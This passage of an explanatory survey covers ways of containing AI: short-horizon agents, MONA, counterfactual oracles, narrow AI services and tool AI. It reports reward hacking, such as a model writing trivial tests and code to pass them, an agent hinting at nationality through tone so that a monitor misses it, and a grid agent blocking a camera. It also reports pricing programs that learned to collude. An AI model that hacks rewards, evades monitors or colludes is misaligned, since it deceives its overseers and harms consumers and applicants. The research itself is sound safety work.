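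- By assumption, every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
- A small β gives the true model a large head start over all the memory-hungry models combined. A false model can gain on the truth only through lucky predictions. If the head start is c to 1, the chance that these models keep regaining the lead forever is below 1/c.

Eventually, then, only benign models can lead. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, less and less often. A second theorem shows that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, but they don't prove it.

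#### Assumptions a real system would break

The true world has to be among the models the agent considers, so the agent has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no computer could do. Cohen and colleagues defend studying such an agent by comparing it to minimax, the basic theory of two-player games, without which nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero.

The memory assumption has only slight support, from a comparison of ten game-playing and control programs in which those for larger environments tended to use wider networks. A modern neural network also has no explicit list of world models whose memory use a designer could penalise.

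The guarantee holds only in the limit, with no figure for how many episodes it takes. Cohen and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Companies would break the sealed-room assumption first. A commercial agent that browses the web and writes to other people's computers can affect the outside world during an episode, while it can still collect the reward.

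Even if the room is perfect, the operator leaves it with the agent's answers. The agent earns reward for a convincing answer, which may be wrong if the operator can't recognise errors. Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe kind of failure because operators can return and ask for the best argument against the last proposal. That works for a research idea that people will test, but less well for a bridge whose flaw appears after it opens.

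### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a short horizon to systems that people can actually train. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each action with all the rewards that follow it (ignoring discounting):

credit for step i = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.

An early action that makes later rewards easier to get therefore becomes more common, whether or not anybody wanted it. MONA passes no credit back from later steps:

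credit for step i = rᵢ + approvalᵢ.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. So the agent can still learn long plans, provided each step looks useful to the overseer.

The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues built three environments where this could happen and graded the steps the same way for both training methods.

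In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but was not instructed to check that they covered the problem. One problem was to remove consecutive duplicates from a list. After ordinary training, the Gemini model wrote repeated tests with an empty list as input, then a program that always returned an empty list.

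In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in all of them. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than that. A monitor found almost no mentions of nationality, but the agent conveyed it through tone. For two teachers who were identical except for nationality, each with $355 a year left after expenses, the agent described the Welsh one's debt-to-income ratio as "very low" and warned that the English one had "very little disposable income".

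The third is Camera Dropbox, a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one of the boxes can push both into the hole and score twice.

| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests, then code | High measured score, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured score, better results on hidden tests |
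| Loan applications | Above 0.4; changing the nationality changes the decisions | About 0.4; changing the nationality has no effect |
| Camera Dropbox | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box |

#### The calculation in Camera Dropbox

Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. If the intended route delivers one box in 6 moves and the hack delivers two in 20, the totals are 0.94 and 1.80, so an agent that maximises total reward blocks the camera.

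The team set the approval for each move to the total reward that an agent following the intended strategy could still earn from the new position. This total excludes the reward for a second box. Suppose one push leaves the job five moves from completion and another, towards the camera, leaves it seven moves away. Their approvals are 0.95 and 0.93, so the MONA agent chooses the first.

Random errors in the approval can easily exceed a difference of 0.02. When the team added noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with heavy noise, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack. The horizon could be longer when the hack took more steps to set up, but in practice nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes.

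One set of training runs started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this habit too, training the agent to push in a single box.

#### Why it didn't write easy tests anyway

Tests with an empty list are correct, so they should earn full marks under MONA as well. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner thought that the grader, though told to check correctness, also scored thorough tests slightly higher. The model initially had no strong tendency to write trivial tests, and MONA added no incentive to write them. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

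MONA therefore removes the pressure towards a hack, but something else has to favour the honest option. Lindner expects human overseers to favour it even if they don't spot the hack, because the hack's early steps usually look odd. Rating odd-looking steps slightly lower would be enough.

MONA doesn't address hacks that fit into one step. Some agents wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the team discouraged this by penalising long programs. Lindner argues that such hacks are easier to catch because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead people. This depends on choosing steps small enough that people can judge them and that none can do unacceptable damage.

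### Counterfactual oracles

A short horizon can also help with an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Answers alone can have a lot of influence. In an example from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, people trust an oracle's stock market forecasts, so if it predicts that prices will rise, investors may buy and push prices up. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to give such self-fulfilling forecasts.

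Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose an oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally and at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automated judge waits for the real outcome and scores the hidden answer. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down *before* anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

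I × −(F − o)²,

where F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the average value that F would have if nobody read the prediction. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because there is no reward in any episode that has readers.

They trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a company would make a profit of b with no forecast, publishing a forecast of o changed its profit to 0.7b + 0.6o. For a company with b = 6, an oracle rewarded for accurate *published* forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. Its published forecasts are wrong because people react to them.

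This is the right kind of error for warnings. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The most accurate prediction available is exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care and the risk stays at 90%. A counterfactual oracle would predict 90%, and the patient would get the care. But the hospital would have to hide some predictions to train the oracle, and the patients whose predictions were hidden might not get extra care.

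The method also needs questions that a machine can score. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Users cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) explains that the idea also works for a program that has no reward function and only predicts the next item in a sequence. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* questions whether the idea extends beyond boxed oracles to AI systems that are meant to cooperate with people.

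Hudson proposes a different remedy, in which two or more predictors forecast the result of each possible action. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor then can't raise its score by steering people towards a more predictable outcome, because that improves the others' accuracy equally. This method doesn't require hiding any answers, but its main theorem assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities.

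### Foresight moves to the overseer

A MONA agent gets its long-term guidance from the overseer's approval, so errors in the overseer's foresight become errors in training. Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer imagines how the rest will go. The finished book would be propaganda for AI, but the overseer pictures only a bestseller and approves. The agent is then rewarded for starting a bad long-term plan, even though it received no reward from later steps.

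Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for instance by making a rater expect good results. They reply that the agent then has to fool the overseer within one step, and that a plan the overseer can't follow earns no extra approval if it later works. Overseers also don't need to be able to carry out a plan themselves, since judging a plan is easier than producing one.

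Letting the overseer see what happens next improves its foresight but brings the hacking back. In the loan task, the team based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent soon learned again to hint at nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy picked up the hints. A prediction market could fail in a similar way if traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score, because the overseer would then approve without knowing why.

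*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from simple learned classifiers. The approval for each move was the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of the hack.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

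The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they aren't an independent replication. In the third, the agent mostly failed at the task. It had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained for longer would learn to do the task properly or to hack it.

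### Long-term aims from short-term training

Training for immediate reward may still produce an agent with longer-term aims. Krueger and colleagues saw a version of this when population-based training taught programs to give up immediate reward for a later gain. Hudson lists other ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes, including learning an internal search and carrying over behaviour from historical data to a setting where its predictions have effects. Farquhar and colleagues add that if developers give a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

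They also explain why they can't prove that a short horizon rules out multi-step hacks. In their example, an agent chooses once between two paths. The upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100.

| Steps counted | Upper path | Lower path | Choice | Total actually received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
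| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The agent with the shortest horizon reaches the 100 by luck. If that 100 were the reward for a hack, myopia would not have prevented the hack. Farquhar and colleagues reply that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, since few strategies look good by accident while doing hidden harm. This is reasonable for hacks with many precise steps, but it doesn't cover a model that already has long-term aims from another part of its training.

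### The cost of a short horizon

Companies have a reason to prefer long horizons, because ordinary training earns more measured reward almost by definition. In the programming task, a company that looked only at the measured score would have rejected MONA, although MONA's code did better on the hidden tests. Developers who can measure the code's true quality have a commercial reason to use a short horizon there, but if they could measure it cheaply, they could also train on it.

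MONA would often sacrifice more performance than it did in the experiments, where the extra reward from ordinary training came from hacks. When the reward is accurate, a short horizon sacrifices real performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have approved it, so MONA would probably never have learned it.

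In theory, the performance loss is limited, because MONA does at least as well as a human expert if the approval accurately reflects how well that expert would do from each new position. Developers can also count rewards from a few later steps instead of none, giving up some safety for better performance. The loss should be smallest on tasks that are already short, like the bounded jobs in a system of separate AI services.

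Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought monitoring for hacks and fixing them would be enough. They recommended considering it sooner where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't fully trust their monitor. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

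## Comprehensive AI services: replacing general agents with narrow systems

A short horizon is least limiting on tasks that are already short, so another way to contain AI is to divide long tasks into short ones and give each to a separate system. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed organising all advanced AI this way and called the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In Mateusz's summary, a service delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources and time. A general agent instead pursues open-ended goals for as long as it runs.

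The services become comprehensive because some of them develop new services. If no system exists for a job, people ask for one, and the development services build and test it. Drexler argues that such a collection could eventually do everything useful that a superintelligent general agent could do, without containing any system that has goals for the world as a whole.

One of Drexler's examples is a translation system, which could contain more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person has and still only turn one text into another. Each job ends when the translation is finished, so planning beyond that point is not rewarded. Drexler therefore wants to limit a system's task rather than its knowledge.

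Drexler also argues that strong optimisation makes a service safer. If developers select for quality and efficiency, a translator that spends computing time on anything besides translation will lose to one that doesn't. This is a good reason to expect less wasted effort, but selecting for efficiency can also favour cheating, as with Sakana's kernel.

### Designing a drug with separate services

A common worry about general agents is that one told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that biomedical research is not a single task. It consists of many jobs that need different skills, and laws already require human oversight of the riskiest ones. The services for designing a drug might look like this:

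| Service | What it receives | What it may return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literature search | Papers about one disease | Proteins that a drug might act on, with the evidence |
| Structure prediction | The amino acid sequence of one protein | The protein's shape |
| Molecule design | The shape, a size limit and one day of computing | 500 candidate molecules |
| Toxicity prediction | The molecules, without the design service's scores | An estimate of harm for each |
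| Experiment planning | The 20 molecules that researchers chose | A laboratory procedure |
| Laboratory robot | A procedure that a safety reviewer approved | Measurements |

Researchers choose the disease, the protein and the 20 molecules, while doctors and regulators control any trials on people. No service can spend money or contact anyone outside the laboratory. The molecule design service doesn't receive the name of the disease.

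The division also gives people several places to catch a mistake. If the design service exploits an error in its own scoring, its molecules still have to pass a toxicity test that the search did not use. Mateusz suggests further precautions against searching too aggressively, such as favouring molecules similar to drugs that people have already tested.

However, these limits apply to each job separately, and people can repeat a job. Choosing the best of 500 molecules is about 9 bits of selection. Suppose a manager writes a script that runs the design service 2,000 times and keeps the molecules with the lowest predicted toxicity. The script has searched a million molecules, which is about 20 bits, without any service exceeding its limits. Some of the molecules it keeps will be ones that the toxicity service wrongly rates as safe. Drexler's proposal includes services that coordinate other services,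 so designers also need to limit the total amount of searching.

Mateusz describes a half-serious proposal for controlling what passes between services. Developers would train a scientist AI only on research translated into Sumerian, and a weaker AI would translate its answers about medicine into English. To manipulate a person, the scientist AI would first have to trick the translator. If it escaped, new Sumerian text on the internet would reveal the escape.

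### Other proposals for useful but limited AI

Karnofsky's tool AI leaves the final step, carrying out a plan, to a person. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument that if programmers can separate calculating the best action from executing it, they can leave out the execution. His tool could calculate plans for anything, whereas Drexler's services have bounded tasks but may act by themselves, as a self-driving car does.

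In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues for prohibiting systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. According to the chapter *Engineering the future*, systems with just one of these properties, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous) or AlphaGo (capable), cause the fewest problems. Systems with two need much more careful management.

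Aguirre expects people to combine such tools into larger systems whose parts they can monitor. The combined system could be both general and highly capable, although no single part would be both. If a system acts autonomously, he wants its developers to state the probability of failure and justify the figure.

All of these proposals assume that an AI system can be useful enough without being able to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz calls this the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities Conjecture". The conjecture is that some combinations of abilities, such as great skill in chemistry with little skill in persuasion or hacking, would deliver many of the benefits of superintelligence without letting the system do enormous damage that nobody could stop. Mateusz lists whether this zone exists, and how large it is, as open questions. A commenter on the post doubts that anyone currently knows how to get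 excellent reasoning in one domain without also getting general reasoning.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give a reason to think the zone exists. They argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act, so removing any one of these would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. A narrow agent has limited intelligence. Developers can train it on data for one task, or have it learn that task by imitating a general model. They can also restrict its actions, for instance to driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. Bengio and colleagues think people might be able to operate such agents safely, but warn that several of them could collude.

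The proposed Scientist AI would have broad knowledge but no goals. It would only estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

### Why companies prefer agents

An agent can often do a job faster than a tool that waits for a person. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a trading program. If human checking takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed, a limit that doesn't apply to an agent that acts without human checks.

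People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", humans and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because a human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Gwern adds that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more from them. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do at least as well as a tool. But that comparison leaves out the damage an agent might do. Many of the useful choices, such as which examples to study next, also have little effect on the outside world and don't require access to resources such as a bank account.

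Drexler accepts that competition will put AI in charge of fast decisions, such as guiding a missile. For slower, more important decisions, he expects leaders to keep their authority and choose from excellent options that AI has prepared. On competition, Karnofsky argues that people who would release an unsafe agent to gain power would probably ignore safety theory too, so stopping them requires security measures.

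Drexler's point about leaders is plausible, but most work is neither missile guidance nor national strategy. Google's data-centre operators, for instance, asked for a cooling system that could act by itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes the AI companies' work on agents to customer demand.

### Plans that people carry out

Leaving the final action to a person doesn't help much if the person can't tell that a plan is dangerous. Gwern notes that a tool's summary might leave out an important drawback, and that people check a tool less as they come to trust it.

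*Tools want to become agents* describes a related problem. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses the available resources, the most powerful resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge.

How serious this is depends on what the system can output. A service that writes business plans can recommend giving itself more authority, but a molecule design service can't, because it outputs only molecules. This restriction greatly reduces the number of ways an answer can influence people, although a molecule can still be unsafe.

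Drexler proposes a different way to score services that give advice. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if people adopt it, and they adopt it 40% of the time after a balanced description and 90% of the time after an exaggerated one.

| Basis for the score | Balanced description | Exaggerated description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results achieved | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Results if people adopt the plan | 10 | 10 |

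An AI adviser scored on the results it achieves has an incentive to exaggerate, because exaggerating can persuade people to adopt its plan. If it is instead scored as though people will adopt the plan, exaggerating does not raise its score. But somebody then has to estimate the value of plans that nobody tried, and the adviser could still raise its score by fooling whoever makes the estimate. Drexler also warns that competition between developers for customers may favour advice that sounds appealing over advice that is good.

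Drexler would therefore have other AI systems look for flaws in each proposal. This check fails if those systems collude with the adviser. He considers that unlikely because deceptive collusion would depend on peculiar and fragile conditions.

### Pricing programs that learned to collude

Narrow programs can cooperate against people's interests without deceiving anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two firms that sold competing products. Each firm's program repeatedly chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what both firms had charged in the previous round. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

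They learned by trial and error, using Q-learning. Each program kept an estimate of the long-term profit from every price in every situation. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 choices, that made 3,375 estimates. After each round, it updated one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much it values future profit. In the main experiments δ was 0.95.

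To measure collusion, the researchers compared the firms' profits with those from full competition and those from a shared monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If a firm earns £100 a day under competition and £200 at the monopoly price, a daily profit of £185 is a gain of 85%. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the learning settings tested.

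The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When one firm undercut the other, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. Suppose each firm earns 10 a round at the high price. By undercutting, a firm earns 15 once, then 6 in each of the next three rounds, before its profit returns to 10. It gains 5 immediately and later loses

4 × (δ + δ² + δ³).

Undercutting is unprofitable with δ = 0.95, where the loss is about 10.8, but profitable with δ = 0.35, where the loss is about 2.1. In the experiments, reducing δ to 0.35 cut the average profit gain to 16%, and much of what remained could have come from the programs having only 15 prices to choose from. A short horizon therefore removed most of the collusion, as did deleting the programs' memory of past prices.

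Once training had finished, changing its strategy would usually have raised a program's profit by less than 0.5%, so the high prices were not a failure to optimise. Collusion decreased with three or four firms but remained substantial, and it persisted when the firms' costs differed or demand changed randomly.

With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 590 days if they set one price a minute, although prices started to rise much earlier. These results come from a simulated market, and Calvano and colleagues point out that collusion is hard to detect in real markets.

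Collusion may also arise without punishment. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which short-sighted programs with no memory kept profits high, probably because they had failed to learn the best strategy. In simulations of stock trading, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that some programs punished rivals for trading too aggressively, while others made high profits because they shared a bias in how they learned.

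Inspecting one of these pricing programs would reveal nothing alarming, since it only picks a permitted price to make its own firm more money. The harm comes from how the programs interact, so somebody has to monitor the market as a whole. Drexler is right that designers can disrupt collusion, but a firm that did so by deleting its program's memory would give up the extra profit. Competition law gives the firm little reason to do this, because the law mostly targets explicit agreements.

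### A narrow tool in the wrong hands

The other safeguards assume that the user means well. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company published a warning about their own molecule-design model. The model normally avoided toxic molecules, but when the researchers reversed that part of its objective, it proposed thousands of dangerous ones. It had no general intelligence and did nothing outside its domain.

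Dividing the work into services doesn't remove the risk of misuse, because a poisoner could use the same toxicity predictor that a drug developer needs. Drexler acknowledges that AI services could help people with harmful aims. The risk depends on who can use the tools and who can alter them.

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) calls for strict limits on the public release of powerful systems, similar to those on details of nuclear technology, because anyone with a copy can usually remove its built-in safeguards. He also describes controls for the chips that run AI. A chip could be made to stop working outside an approved location, or when its owner's licence for a certain amount of computing runs out. These controls suit large general models better than narrow ones, which often need far less computing. For a small model that designs molecules, developers would have to rely more on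 checking who uses it.

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to estimate the probability that a question or its answer could lead to harm, and withholding the answer if that probability is too high. They acknowledge that people could misuse Scientist AI itself. For example, a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to achieve some goal and carrying out each answer. They conclude that technical measures also need the support of laws and international agreements.

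Aguirre was still arguing for tools in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from May 2026. He called for AI built for particular purposes, with legal liability and limits on access.

### The forecast in December 2026

Drexler expected developers to build broad abilities by combining many specialised systems. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for a generic system to learn. AI companies have since done something close to that, by training general models on text from every field and selling them as agents. These models now translate, write software and prove theorems. The same family of Claude models that proved the Riemann Hypothesis also wrote a proof checker. ARIA cancelled its £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning partly because general models were likely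 to acquire the same abilities.

Specialised systems are still used for tasks such as predicting protein structures and controlling equipment. AlphaFold works with amino acid sequences, and a cooling controller uses sensor readings to choose among thousands of settings every few minutes. A language model's skill with text helps little with either task.

Parts of Drexler's proposal survive in how people use general models. AlphaEvolve gives a language model one bounded job, modifying a program, and uses separate code to score the results. Mathematicians accept an agent's proof only after a proof checker has verified it. The task is limited in both cases, but the model is capable of much else, so safety depends on what the model can access.

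Drexler never ruled out general agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". In 2019 he argued that people would have, or could easily have, comprehensive services before such agents arrived, and could use those services for advice and security. General models came before comprehensive services, so people now use the models to find and fix the security flaws that a hostile agent might exploit.

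### Keeping an ability out of a general model

A general model would be easier to contain if developers could remove its dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones. Mateusz gives evidence from early 2025 that a model can have some abilities without others. OpenAI's o1 model could answer PhD-level science questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses. OpenAI's Deep Research system failed to add four-digit numbers, which the older GPT-4o did easily. However, these gaps were unintended, and later training could close them.

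Mateusz also compares AI with people. Someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others, which suggests a common core of general intelligence. But people with dyslexia or dyscalculia have trouble with reading or arithmetic while their general intelligence is unaffected. Whether an AI model could be designed to have a similar gap is an open question.

A model that never shows an ability may still have it. The chess engine Leela failed thousands of puzzles but could solve them after researchers adjusted the activity in one layer of its network. Training a general model to refuse questions about weapons could similarly leave the knowledge in place for anyone who can modify the model.

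Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start works better than trying to suppress it later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of language models' training data, without noticeably harming the models' other abilities. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that kind of text, far more than models that had received safety training afterwards.

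But the filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody put it in the prompt. In the drug laboratory, the literature service could supply it by passing on a paper that contained it. A general agent with a web browser could look it up.
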